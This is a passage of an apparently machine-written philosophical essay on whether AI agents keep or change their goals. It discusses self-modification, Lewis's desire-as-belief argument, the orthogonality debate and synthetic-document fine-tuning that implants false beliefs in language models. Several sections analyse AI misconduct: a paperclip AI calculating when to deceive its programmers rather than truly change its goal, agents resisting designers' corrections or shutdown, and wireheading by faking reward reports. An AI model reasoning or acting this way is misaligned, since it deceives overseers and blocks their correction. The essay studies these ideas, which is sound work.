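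Suppose the agent plays one game a day forever, a win counts 1, and it wins 60% of its games when it tries. With γ at 0.9, an endless run of perfect scores is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so honest play is worth 6. If the agent types the command, it will no longer have any reason to prefer a good move to a bad one, so suppose it then loses every game.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
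|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent expects perfect scores for the rest of its life if it changes its goal. The realistic agent predicts the same future but judges it by the number of wins, which would be zero. The ignorant agent also counts wins, but it assumes that it would keep playing as well as before.

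Everitt and colleagues prove that these results hold beyond chess. For a hedonistic agent with any original goal, no plan beats setting every score to 1. In the worst case, the agent would then care only about surviving to enjoy its scores, and people might struggle to stop it. An ignorant agent sees no difference between rewriting itself and not, and might wreck its own circuits by accident.

If a realistic agent starts out choosing the best actions according to u₁, every later version of it will also do so in any situation it actually reaches. It may still edit itself, for instance to run faster, but only in ways that don't make things worse as judged by u₁. In 2012 Hibbard had proved a weaker result, that *some* best plan involves no self-modification. This leaves open that an agent indifferent between several best plans might pick a destructive one, as the ignorant agent can.

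Self-modification is harmless to an agent's original goal if and only if the agent both foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. If that goal is bad, an agent that meets these conditions will keep pursuing it.

The positive half of this result is close to true by definition, as Everitt and colleagues partly concede, because an agent that correctly works out what is best by u₁ will do well by u₁. The failures are more informative. Omohundro expected almost every sufficiently powerful AI to preserve its goals, but a hedonistic agent could be extremely intelligent and still rewrite its utility function at the first chance. Whether an agent protects its goal depends on how its designers, or its training, made it evaluate the future.

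### Wireheading

Wireheading means tampering with one's own reward. The word comes from experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains gave up food and sex to keep pressing a button. Omohundro's example is a chess robot that could skip the chess and just increase the register that counts its wins, much like the AI that wrote a huge number into its own memory unit. This would tempt only a robot whose goal was the number, since a false count wouldn't help a robot that wanted to win games.

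The hedonistic chess player probably doesn't abandon its goal for an easier one when it wireheads, although it looks that way. It always followed the rule of getting the highest score by whatever utility function it had at the time, and it still follows that rule after typing the command. Miller and colleagues concluded that the designers of the memory unit had been wrong about its goal from the start. The same is probably true here, and winning at chess was never the player's terminal goal, even though its designer wrote "win at chess" in the only place the system had for a goal.

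Everitt and colleagues use the word "wireheading" more narrowly, for interfering with the evidence or reward that comes in from outside. They don't apply it to an agent that rewrites its utility function, which is the only case their theorem covers. Suppose u₁ is the reward that the chess program sends, and a second bug lets the agent make the program report a win every day. A realistic agent will value honest play at 6, rewriting its utility function at 0 and faking the reports at 10. So it won't rewrite its utility function, and the goal it has kept will lead it to wirehead by faking the reports. It will also have a reason to stop any programmer who tries to give it a better goal.

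In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau studied agents that control their own inputs through a "delusion box". The box undermined agents that sought reward, a goal or correct predictions of their inputs. Only an agent that sought knowledge behaved as intended, presumably because it could learn nothing from inputs it had made up itself.

### When others can read the goal

Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's utility function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This is reasonable for a machine solving chess problems alone, but the assumption fails if other agents can see the machine's goal and respond to it.

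In an extreme example from Miller and colleagues, a villain with a brain scanner holds a gun to your head. He will shoot you and destroy everything you value unless you change what you value. Pretending won't work, because the scanner would show it. By your present values, your best option is to change them.

Such cases are rarer than they may seem, because an agent that would do better by acting differently can usually do so without changing its goal. It has a reason to change the goal only if it expects the change to lead to better results by its current utility function. Miller and colleagues think this will generally require that the agent cares how others treat it and that others can observe at least part of its utility function.

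They tell a story about an AI that wants only paperclips. Its programmers are alarmed at how clever it has become and are considering switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would realise it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was too powerful to switch off. So it rewrites its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and later makes the code easier for them to read.

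An AI that wants to make paperclips would rather pretend to change its goal than really change it, if it could be sure of fooling its programmers. Suppose it expects to make 1,000 more paperclips if it pretends and they believe it, 400 if it really changes its goal, and none if they catch it pretending and switch it off. If the chance of fooling them is p, pretending yields an expected 1,000p paperclips, so a real change is better only when p is below 0.4. On these numbers, the AI would come to share the programmers' concerns if they could detect a pretence more than 60% of the time, and would otherwise deceive them.

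An agent might also change its goal to deter threats. Omohundro credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function, even if revenge would set back its other goals, and then show this to its enemies, who may then decide not to attack. Changing its goal could also help an agent bargain. If two agents have to split $100 and get nothing unless they agree, and one has visibly made itself hate any share below $80, the other will probably settle for $20, but if both have done this, neither will get anything.

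The oddest case in Miller and colleagues' paper is a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies. It makes itself hate green paperclips and lets its enemies know, so that they will make green paperclips to torment it. The plan succeeds by its original goal, which counted paperclips of every colour.

Weakness, like strategy, can lead an agent to change its own goals. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to start wanting to promote a marketer's products. A system defeated in war might agree to changes that preserve some of its goals to avoid destruction.

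### An instrumental reason for a terminal change

In each of these cases, the agent changes its goal to serve its old one, but the new goal isn't instrumental. Suppose the paperclip AI later becomes so powerful that nobody could switch it off. If it had been serving its programmers only to stay switched on, it would now stop, like Bostrom's calculator of pi. But in the story, it no longer wants to turn anyone into paperclips. The old goal no longer fully controls what the agent does, so the change remains even if the agent loses the belief that led to it.

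The AI in the story even worries that its earlier self might have hidden a program to restore the original goal. It spends resources looking for one, because returning to the original goal would be a disaster by its new utility function. The goal-preservation argument now applies to the new goal.

Changing its goal can lead an agent to oppose the goal it started with. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that seal an alliance by both adopting a utility function that gives paperclips and thumbtacks equal weight. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its values. Suppose war would leave 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, and giving in would leave no paperclips and 300 thumbtacks. The shared function assigns 100 to war and 150 to giving in, so they give in. The former paperclip maximiser now hates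 paperclips, even though it had a good reason for each change when it agreed to it.

An agent that changes its goal could protect itself by making the first change conditional, so that it would never change again in a way that was worse by the standard of its original goal. But potential allies will trust the agent less if a condition tied to its old goal makes its new goal easier to undo.

Learning sets off these changes, since the agent has to find out that others exist, what they want and how much of its goal they can see. A perfectly rational agent could therefore gain a new terminal goal by learning facts, though this depends on the other agents around it. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent to keep its utility function. They suggest that many evenly matched AIs, all struggling to survive, might instead each give up nearly everything they originally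 wanted and converge on almost the same goal. No one has observed either situation, and the argument for the second relies on reasoning about how such a competition would have to go.

### Goals about goals, and goals that cost too much to keep

An agent's utility function may also refer to itself. Omohundro gives the deliberately contrived example of an agent that wants the utility function stored inside it to have the value zero for as long as possible. Its best option is to overwrite that function.

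Bostrom gives more familiar examples. Someone may want, as an end in itself, to become a person moved by compassion. A couple may decide to have a child although neither is fond of children, fully expecting to love this one for its own sake. They may want to be people who care about someone in that way, or they may want the experience of being parents, which brings the change in values with it. Similarly, the carpenter may have chosen her trade partly because she hoped to come to love it. If so, she gained a new terminal goal by pursuing an old one, and the goal-preservation argument gave her no reason to avoid it.

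The remaining exception arises because a utility function takes up memory and takes time to use. Suppose the courier robot's function includes a long clause about how to rank parcels damaged by volcanic ash. Keeping the clause slows the robot's planning, which reduces its utility by 0.01. The robot has one chance in a thousand of ever needing the clause, which would then add 0.5, so on average the clause adds only 0.0005. The robot does better to delete it, even though it will then have no preference about how to rank those parcels if a volcano erupts.

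Learning can make part of a goal useless in the same way. The agent whose wants depended on a mathematical conjecture needs only half of its goal once it has a proof. Miller and colleagues note that it might delete the other half to save memory. If the proof is sound, the deletion will never change what the agent does, so the result hardly counts as a new goal.

These are all exceptions to step 4. The agent still judges the change by its present goal, as steps 1 and 2 require, but in these cases a future self with a different goal would serve the present goal better. The conclusion therefore needs the word "usually", but the rest of the reasoning still holds.

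### Changes that nobody chooses

A more serious limit is that the argument covers only changes an agent chooses. Everitt and colleagues don't count adjusting behaviour with experience as self-modification. They treat the learner as following a single policy from the start, because a policy specifies what to do after every possible history. Their theorem therefore doesn't apply to wants that build up through habit. An agent that reinterprets its goal in new concepts doesn't think it is replacing the goal, so it sees no change to refuse. And when developers train a network further, they alter its parameters without giving it a choice.

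The argument does imply that an agent would try to prevent such changes if it foresaw them. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a mistake in its utility function. They also warn that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns what to value would want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. Armstrong notes that starting with no values wouldn't help, because such an agent would have no motive to learn anything. Dewey's value learner avoids the problem only because its rule for learning what to value is a fixed goal.

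Arbital distinguishes wanting to keep a goal from managing to keep it. An agent that understands how its code affects the world will want stable preferences, but it may lack the skill to edit itself without damaging them. It would then have to be cautious enough not to edit itself.

Sometimes, though, an agent does better by its own standard if it risks its goal. Suppose a paperclip maker can install an upgrade that triples its output but has a 10% chance of scrambling its goal, after which it would make no paperclips. On average the upgrade multiplies its output by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the agent should accept if nothing safer is available. If it accepts ten such offers, its goal has only about a 35% chance of surviving. So an agent can follow the goal-preservation argument, judging each offer by its current utility function and foreseeing the risk correctly, and still probably lose its goal.

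The argument also assumes that the agent already has a definite goal. Omohundro argues that agents will acquire one because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles, burning fuel without becoming better off by its own standards. A system that examines itself will want to eliminate such weaknesses, and in the limit it will behave as if it had a single utility function.

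Bostrom doubts that the pressure to become consistent is always so strong. An agent that never meets anyone ready to exploit its inconsistencies may lose little by keeping them. But if Omohundro is right and the traveller does make its preferences consistent, it has to reverse one of the three. Its favourite city becomes New York if it reverses the first, Chicago if it reverses the second, and Memphis if it reverses the third. It can't use its utility function to choose among these, because it doesn't have one yet. The goal-preservation argument applies only after the choice, when the agent has a consistent ranking to protect.

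People may be in the traveller's position most of the time. Bostrom says we often seem happy to let our final values drift, perhaps because we don't know precisely what they are. Totschnig raises a different objection, that even an agent with a perfectly clear goal might come to think it had no good reason to pursue it.

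## Whether discovering that a goal is unjustified can change it

In Totschnig's argument from meaning, the agent keeps following its goal but interprets it differently. Totschnig also argues that a general AI will give up a goal altogether if it finds no good reason for having it, and he considers this argument incontrovertible.

### The argument from validity

The argument has four steps:

1. An AI as capable as a person would have a general understanding of the world, including its own construction and history.
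2. It would therefore understand what goals are.
3. A goal has a claim on an agent only through some value or principle that the goal serves. Without one, the goal is "irrelevant and moot".
4. So the AI will adopt only a goal that seems valid to it by the values it recognises.

The argument leaves open which goal the AI would adopt, because that depends on where values come from, which philosophers haven't settled. Values might exist in the world regardless of what anyone thinks, or they might come from reason, evolution or the agent's own will. Whichever of these accounts is true, Totschnig expects a general AI to change its original goal once it discovers values in that source. If so, fears of an AI that turns the universe into paperclips are unfounded, but people also can't hope to keep a superhuman AI under control.

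The prediction is hard to accept if values come from the agent's own will. An AI that wills only to make paperclips would find that same goal when it examined its will.

Step 3 also leads to a regress. If a goal needs a value to support it, one can ask what supports the value. Perhaps some values need no support, but then making paperclips might be one of them. Totschnig mentions knowledge and justice as things an autonomous agent might devote itself to. Totschnig would have to explain why they can end the regress when paperclips can't.

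The biggest gap is between steps 3 and 4. A goal can motivate an agent even if the agent has no good reason to pursue it. Suppose the courier robot becomes certain that nothing justifies delivering parcels. Its utility function scores deliveries the same whether or not they are justified, so every route keeps the expected utility it had before, and the robot still heads for the tunnel.

A robot with a different utility function, one that counted only worthwhile deliveries, would stop if it discovered that its deliveries weren't worthwhile, but it would still be following its original goal.

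Learning where a goal came from might seem more unsettling. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) describes a pill that makes you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Once you find out about the pill, you no longer have grounds for the belief, even if it is true. Some philosophers similarly argue that we have no grounds for holding our values, because natural selection shaped them without regard to whether they were correct. An AI could make a similar argument about the values it got from training.

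A belief is a claim about the world, but a want need not be. If an AI wants paperclips because it believes they are valuable, learning how it came to believe this may undermine the want. If it simply wants them, there is no such belief to undermine. Similarly, a carpenter might learn that her love of the work grew out of fifteen years of being paid for it, find this interesting, and go on loving the work.

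### Whether a belief can move anyone by itself

According to the Humean theory of motivation, the robot's indifference is only an extreme case of something true of everyone. On this theory, which David Lewis defends in *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988), we do what we believe will serve our desires, and without desires nothing would move us.

Lewis considers an objection in which you must vote on two candidates for a job in a philosophy department. Neiss is an old friend and pleasant to work with. Meane is neither, but is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be best, so a belief seems to have overcome your desires. Lewis replies that you also have a desire to hire the best candidate. It is a cold desire, which gives you no pleasure, but such desires can still move people to act.

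This reply could make the theory true by definition, since one can always credit a person with a cold desire to do whatever she did. In 1987 the philosopher Michael Smith tried to give an independent reason for the theory, using an idea called direction of fit. The idea goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If what the man buys doesn't match his list, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record.

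On Smith's account, a belief that the door is shut tends to disappear when you see the door open, whereas a desire that the door be shut tends to survive and disposes you to shut it. Smith then argues that being motivated means having a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that, like this desire, disposes you to make the world fit it. Since Smith counts any such state as a desire, it follows that nobody acts without one.

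Critics reply that a single state might be both a belief and a desire. Perhaps the belief that you ought to ring your mother responds to evidence and also disposes you to pick up the phone. Smith answers that someone can have the belief without the desire. A person with severe depression may remain certain that she ought to ring and have no inclination to do it. This is good evidence that the belief and the desire are different states in people, but it doesn't show that the belief never produces the desire in someone who is well.

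Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that beliefs sometimes produce desires. He grants that everyone who acts on purpose has a desire to do so, but points out that desires have different origins. Hunger just arises, while the wish to go to the shop after finding the fridge empty comes from reasoning that starts from hunger. Nagel thinks that some other desires come from reasoning that doesn't start from a desire. Suppose a woman learns that a tooth will hurt badly next month unless she has it treated, so she books a dentist's appointment. On Nagel's view, saying that she wants to avoid the pain only repeats that the reason moved her. It doesn't identify an earlier desire that made the reason effective.

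If Nagel is right, then learning a fact can create a desire that is not a means to satisfying an older one. A Humean will say that the woman had always wanted her future to go well. It is hard to see how observing her could settle the matter, since both sides expect her to book the dentist.

The dispute matters less for machines. An engineer could build a planner that predicts events years ahead but whose utility function counts only what happens before Friday. If it predicted that it would be damaged on Saturday, it would do nothing to prevent it. Nagel might call it irrational, but it would still be very good at maximizing its utility function. So even if reasoning creates desires in people, it does so because people are disposed to respond to reasons that way, and a capable agent could lack that disposition.

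Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on the Humean theory of motivation, because even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them.

### The amoralist

Moral beliefs are the most likely exception to the Humean theory, because it sounds odd to say that you know you ought to do something but don't care at all. Internalists about moral judgement hold that such indifference is impossible. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) discusses a strong version of internalism, in which anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it.

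The usual counterexample is the amoralist, who understands morality very well in theory but doesn't care about it. An amoralist might publish excellent papers on ethics and give friends sound moral advice without ever feeling motivated to follow it. Some psychopaths may be like this.

Strong internalists generally accept that such people could exist, but deny that these people make sincere moral judgements. Perhaps the amoralist uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong, or doesn't fully have the concept.

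Dung argues that this defence makes internalism useless as a reason to expect moral behaviour from a very intelligent machine. Internalism doesn't rule out a machine that tells us killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips. It implies only that the machine wasn't making a sincere moral judgement when it spoke. If an agent's judgement counts as sincere only when the agent already has the motivation, its intelligence can't guarantee that it will ever make a sincere moral judgement.

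The same problem affects the argument from validity. If "finding a goal valid" includes being moved by it, an AI could understand all of moral philosophy and find no goal valid in that sense. If it doesn't, the AI could find its own goal invalid and keep pursuing it.

Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and they accept that other motives can override the moral one. This view fits the cases of the depressed daughter and the amoralist much better, but it doesn't imply that moral judgements would motivate an agent that is neither.

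### Lewis's result

Lewis also tried to show that the desire-as-belief thesis, one natural way of connecting desires to beliefs about the good, contradicts decision theory. According to this thesis, a rational agent wants something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. If this were true, changing someone's mind about what is good would automatically change what she wanted, as the argument from validity requires.

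Suppose a voter in the philosophy department is waiting for the result. Let A be the statement that the department hires Meane, and let Å be the statement that hiring Meane would be good. V(A) is how much she wants A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is her probability. The thesis is then:

V(A) = P(Å)

Lewis combines this with an assumption that critics call Invariance, which is that learning A doesn't change how much she wants A. With a subscript A for her state of mind after she learns it, the two together give:

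P(Å) = V(A) = V_A(A) = P_A(Å) = P(Å | A)

The thesis connects her desire with her probability both before and after she learns A, and by Invariance, her desire stays the same. The last step is conditionalisation. So learning that Meane has the job must not change her probability that hiring Meane would be good. The thesis is meant to hold for every rational state of mind, so this must remain true whatever else she learns.

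It doesn't remain true. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.5 that the department will hire Meane and 0.6 that this would be good, and treats the two as independent. Then a colleague who is never wrong tells her that either the department will hire Meane or hiring Meane would be good.

| Possibility | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Meane hired, and this is good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
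| Meane hired, and this is not good | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Meane not hired, but it would be good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Meane not hired, and it would not be good | 0.2 | 0 |

The remark rules out the last possibility, so the probabilities of the other three rise in proportion. Her probability that hiring Meane would be good rises from 0.6 to 0.75, but her probability that it would be good *given that Meane gets the job* is 0.375 / 0.625, which is still 0.6. According to the thesis, she now wants the department to hire Meane to degree 0.75 but will want it only to degree 0.6 when she learns that it has, which contradicts Invariance.

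The proof assumes that she updates by Bayes' rule, that she isn't already certain about A or Å, and that Å is the same statement throughout. It also treats goodness as all or nothing. Critics have objected to nearly every one of these assumptions.

Invariance looks especially weak. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) points out that it conflicts with the standard form of Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. V roughly measures how welcome a piece of news would be. Once the voter is certain that Meane has the job, this is no longer news, so its value on Jeffrey's usual scale falls to zero, however much she wanted it before. However, Bradley and Stefánsson give a separate counterexample to every version of the thesis that allows only two levels of goodness, so the simple thesis fails anyway.

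Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person wants things in proportion to their *expected* goodness. If Meane is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2 to the department, the voter should want to hire Meane to degree 6. Broome thinks Humeans and their opponents should both accept this principle. Bradley and Stefánsson show that it is consistent with decision theory so long as the content of statements about value isn't fixed.

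Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, use the same freedom. The word "here" refers to different places depending on who says it, and on some theories the meaning of "good" similarly depends on the judge's state of mind. If Å becomes a different statement whenever the voter's beliefs change, the proof fails. Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, because nothing then makes Å the statement that A is *objectively* good. This is a problem for anyone who expects an AI to recognise that its goal is foolish, because if what is good depends on the judge's state of mind, a paperclip maximiser may be right to call paperclips good.

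Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep Å fixed but separate facts from values. In their model, a possible world consists of a complete set of ordinary facts and a complete set of truths about value, and its probability is the product of their probabilities. The "before" column in the table fits this model, since 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The colleague's remark mixes a fact about hiring with a claim about value, and the "after" column no longer fits. If the agent learns only ordinary facts, desire-as-belief and Invariance can both hold indefinitely.

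Bradley and List agree with Lewis that three claims can't all be true: that desire for A always matches belief that A is good, that learning A never changes the desire for A, and that whether A is true is sometimes correlated with whether A is good. But they see little reason to insist on the second claim when the third is true. An athlete who jumps well and sprints badly may hope that jumping counts for more in judging who is a good athlete. If she learns that she is going to sprint well, she may hope that sprinting counts for more.

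Their consistent model is awkward for the idea that learning improves goals, because in it ordinary facts don't affect the agent's beliefs about value. However much history or physics the agent learns, its opinion of how good each complete set of facts would be stays the same. The agent's basic desires therefore stay as fixed as the courier's utility function until it learns something about value itself, and the model doesn't include an account of how an agent would do that.

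Philosophers still disagree about Lewis's proof. In *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (2017), Campbell argues that principles Lewis accepted elsewhere refute one of its assumptions. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek suggest that the desire-as-belief thesis might survive in causal decision theory, which rates acts by what they would bring about rather than by what they are evidence for. In *Counterfactual desire as belief* (2010), Williams replies that versions of the proof reappear in some formulations of causal decision theory, and that the formulation that avoids them is objectionable for other reasons.

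Settling the dispute over desire-as-belief, either way, would decide less than Lewis hoped. Bradley and Stefánsson stress that desire-as-belief is a requirement on *rational* agents, and quote Smith's concession that a Humean can accept such requirements. Some people believe they should exercise but don't want to, which may be irrational. An AI could also violate the requirement and still be very good at pursuing a goal such as making paperclips.

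### Goals as ideas open to criticism

Deutsch's followers, the critical rationalists, think that a mind can criticise its goals like any of its other ideas. Eli Tyre, who posts as EpistemicHope, sets out their reasoning in *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*. They argue that a creative mind can understand any idea that a computer can represent, and that it can overcome its inborn tendencies, as people do when they learn to find skydiving exhilarating. Anyone who tried to keep an AI's values fixed would have to stop it from criticising some of its own ideas, which would either destroy its creativity or enslave it. They conclude that people should raise AIs as they raise children, with affection and moral argument.

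Tyre accepts that goals are ideas, but asks how a mind criticises one. A student who plans to become a doctor might start to have doubts. He might ask whether he would be happier as a programmer, or whether he could save more lives by working in finance and giving a tenth of his salary to fight malaria. He might look up what doctors earn. He might realise he chose medicine because he thought his parents would love him only if he became a doctor like his father, and decide he doesn't want to live on those terms. Each criticism depends on something else he cares about, such as happiness, saving lives, money or independence.

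Suppose someone tells him to give up medicine and spend his life painting things orange, because there would then be many more orange things in the world. The reason given is true, but he has no reason to care about it. Someone can persuade him to change a goal only by appealing to another goal he already has.

One can question those other goals in turn. If Alice doesn't care about future generations, Bob can't persuade her to buy a more efficient car for their sake. He can try to persuade her to care about them, but he will have to appeal to something like her sense of fairness or her dislike of suffering. Tyre concludes that an agent's starting goals constrain, but don't fully determine, where criticism can lead it. A paperclip maximiser would consider other goals and reject them all, except as means to more paperclips.

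Tyre offers informal evidence that goals can be stable even when people are free to criticise them. In workshops, people with a low sex drive have tended not to want a higher one, and people with a high sex drive have been horrified at the thought of losing it. But participants were answering a worksheet question about pressing a button that would change everyone in the world, so their answers are only indirect evidence of what they would choose for themselves.

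A critical rationalist could answer that criticism needs only logic. If two goals can't both be achieved, they conflict whatever else the agent wants. This is correct, but logic doesn't determine which goal to drop. Omohundro's traveller with circular preferences could see that they were inconsistent and still have no way to choose a favourite city.

A more promising answer is that goals might support one another in a circle. Suppose a retired teacher gardens to keep fit, keeps fit to look after her grandchildren, and enjoys looking after them largely because they help in the garden. None of these goals is more basic than the others. Tyre anticipates this and says that we can treat the whole circle as one terminal goal. That reply works against the orange paint, which none of her three goals supports.

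It works less well over time. When her knees get worse, the teacher learns that swimming would keep her fitter and that her grandchildren love the pool, so she gives up gardening for swimming. A few years later the grandchildren have moved away, and she looks for company at the pool and starts to coach beginners. Eventually she may care more about how well her pupils swim than about her own fitness. By then none of her original goals remain, although goals she held at the time supported each replacement. Tyre is unsure whether an agent could abandon all the goals it started with, but a circle of this kind seems to allow it.

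So part of the reply doesn't apply to circles. They show that an agent can lose all its original goals through learning and criticism, without any final goal that stays fixed throughout. One could say, with Petersen, that the teacher's real goal was always to make her aims fit together, but a life of chess would have satisfied that goal equally well. Circles don't support the critical rationalists' further claim that criticism tends to *improve* goals. The teacher approves of her present goals by the standard of those same goals, and someone who began with a different circle might end up with different goals and be just as satisfied. A circle also doesn't have to change at all, and an agent with only one terminal goal doesn't have a circle.

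Tyre also uses the idea of a universal mind to argue against its supporters. If a computer can run any program, it can run one that reasons brilliantly and judges every idea by how many paperclips it would produce. If that program can do science and outwit people, it is dangerous whether or not a critical rationalist calls it creative.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear a paperclip maximiser use "intelligence" in two ways. In the orthogonality thesis, they mean *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goal one has. When they say a superintelligent AI would escape human control, they mean *general* intelligence, like ours but greater. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a general intelligence should be able to do this too.

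Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++. People who fear such a machine think it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet in their view it would apparently never work out that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why it would have the first kind of insight but not see the point of reflecting on its goals.

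They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, and general intelligence to the commander, who has to keep working out what the problem is. The commander may decide to lose a battle to win the war, but she is still trying to win the war, so her wider view is also instrumental. An adult who lets a child win at chess seems a better example of revising a goal, but he does it because he already cares whether the child has fun.

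Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent AI would certainly be able to reflect on its final goal, and might sometimes do so. But the goal-preservation argument implies that a paperclip maximiser that reflected on its goal would nearly always keep it.

On the Go program, Häggström distinguishes the ability to consider an idea from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider anything that people can, but greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because this is false. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", then it is also false that keeping a promise is better when doing so doesn't affect the number of wins. If "better" means something else, such as breaking fewer of the Ten Commandments, the program may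 well conclude that keeping promises is better without being motivated to keep them.

This reply is a good one if there is no objective fact about what is better. Häggström acknowledges that it would fail if three contested claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts it. But the reply can't be used to refute the combination, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which is the point in dispute.

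The parts of the Tall Order each have many supporters among philosophers. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it. The survey doesn't show how many hold both views, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. The amoralist also shows that internalism as most philosophers understand it is too weak to support the Tall Order, which needs the much stronger claim that knowing a moral truth, in whatever sense intelligence guarantees, *causes* an agent to act on it.

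The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung quotes, has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation may have a common root, so that removing one capacity would damage the other. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If the hypothesis is right, very intelligent systems might usually be moral. Dung replies that an agent can tell what is right without being motivated to do it, and that the orthogonality thesis concerns motivation. This answers the claim that intelligence *must* bring good goals, but not the weaker claim that the two tend to develop together, which only evidence about how minds develop could settle.

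Dung offers some evidence that discovering a goal is unjustified doesn't change it in AI systems. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train systems to do extremely well on almost any reward function, including senseless ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because this earned points. A reward function is not a goal, so this shows only that a system can become very skilled while its training rewards pointless behaviour. Dung also leaves open whether such training could produce a system that handles a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

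People do give up goals on reflection, and Dung offers two explanations of why a superintelligence might not. One is that our truly final goals are biological drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, and we don't revise those. A hunger striker, for instance, still gets hungry. The other is that an AI's goals may come from a process separate from its reasoning. The first explanation seems too narrow, since the carpenter loves her work for its own sake, and that love isn't a biological drive. The second is more plausible, but it applies only to AIs built that way, not to every intelligent agent.

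Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström pictures an agent's goal as a point that may move as the agent reflects. The point can come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only at the goal morality prescribes if the Tall Order is true. There might also be a few resting places, with the agent's starting goal determining which one it reaches. Or there might be none, and every agent would keep changing its goals as long as it kept thinking. This last possibility is the closest to the claim that learning always creates new motivations, but Häggström mentions it only in passing, as an extreme case.

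Which picture fits an agent depends on how it responds to arguments, and it may respond to bad ones as well as good ones. Dale and Saad note that an AI could change its values because of an argument that evolution had discredited them, even if the argument was unsound. An agent trained on human writing might have picked up the human habit of losing interest in a goal that seems groundless. If so, a bad argument that convinces it could change its goals as effectively as a good one.

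## What language models do after being taught new facts

Researchers can test some of these possibilities on language models. They can implant a belief in one copy of a model, leave another copy alone, and compare what the two copies do.

Unlike the courier robot, a language model has no separate utility function. The same parameters hold its knowledge of Paris and its tendency to refuse to help a burglar, and Heylighen thought such models absorb people's values along with their knowledge. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) might therefore change a model's behaviour even if the facts it teaches give the model no reason to behave differently.

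Training a model on one false claim can disturb its other beliefs. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes tests on two small Llama models. The tests used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a statement as true. Before the larger model was trained on the false claim, the probe gave true statements an average score of 0.90 and false ones 0.02. After training on documents in which the answers to sums depend on where you are in the world, the scores were 0.70 and 0.03, even though the statements were about unrelated matters such as the location of the Great Wall. Training on flight-booking conversations had no such effect, but training on ordinary maths problems did, so falsehood isn't the only possible cause.

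### How researchers implant a belief

Researchers usually teach a language model new facts through synthetic document fine-tuning, which *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes. They first write several paragraphs about a world in which the chosen claim is true, including background and consequences. A language model then lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news stories and textbooks, generates specific ideas for each kind, and writes and revises the documents. The researchers then fine-tune the target model on about 40,000 of these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The web pages, together with a special tag at the start of each synthetic document, make the model less likely to bring up its new belief when nobody has asked about it.

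A model that repeats a claim may not believe it, so Slocum and colleagues measure the depth of a belief in three ways:

- *Generality* is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that depend on it only indirectly. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's budget for equipment repairs.
- *Robustness* is whether the belief survives a challenge. The researchers tell the model that someone has just trained it on something false, or have another model argue against the claim for four turns.
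- *Internal representation* is whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for statements it learned in the ordinary way.

Synthetic documents often succeeded on all three measures. Putting a persuasive statement of the claim in the prompt made the model use the claim in related tasks, but the model tended to drop the belief when challenged. Results also depended heavily on how plausible the claim was. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

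### Four ways to read a change in behaviour

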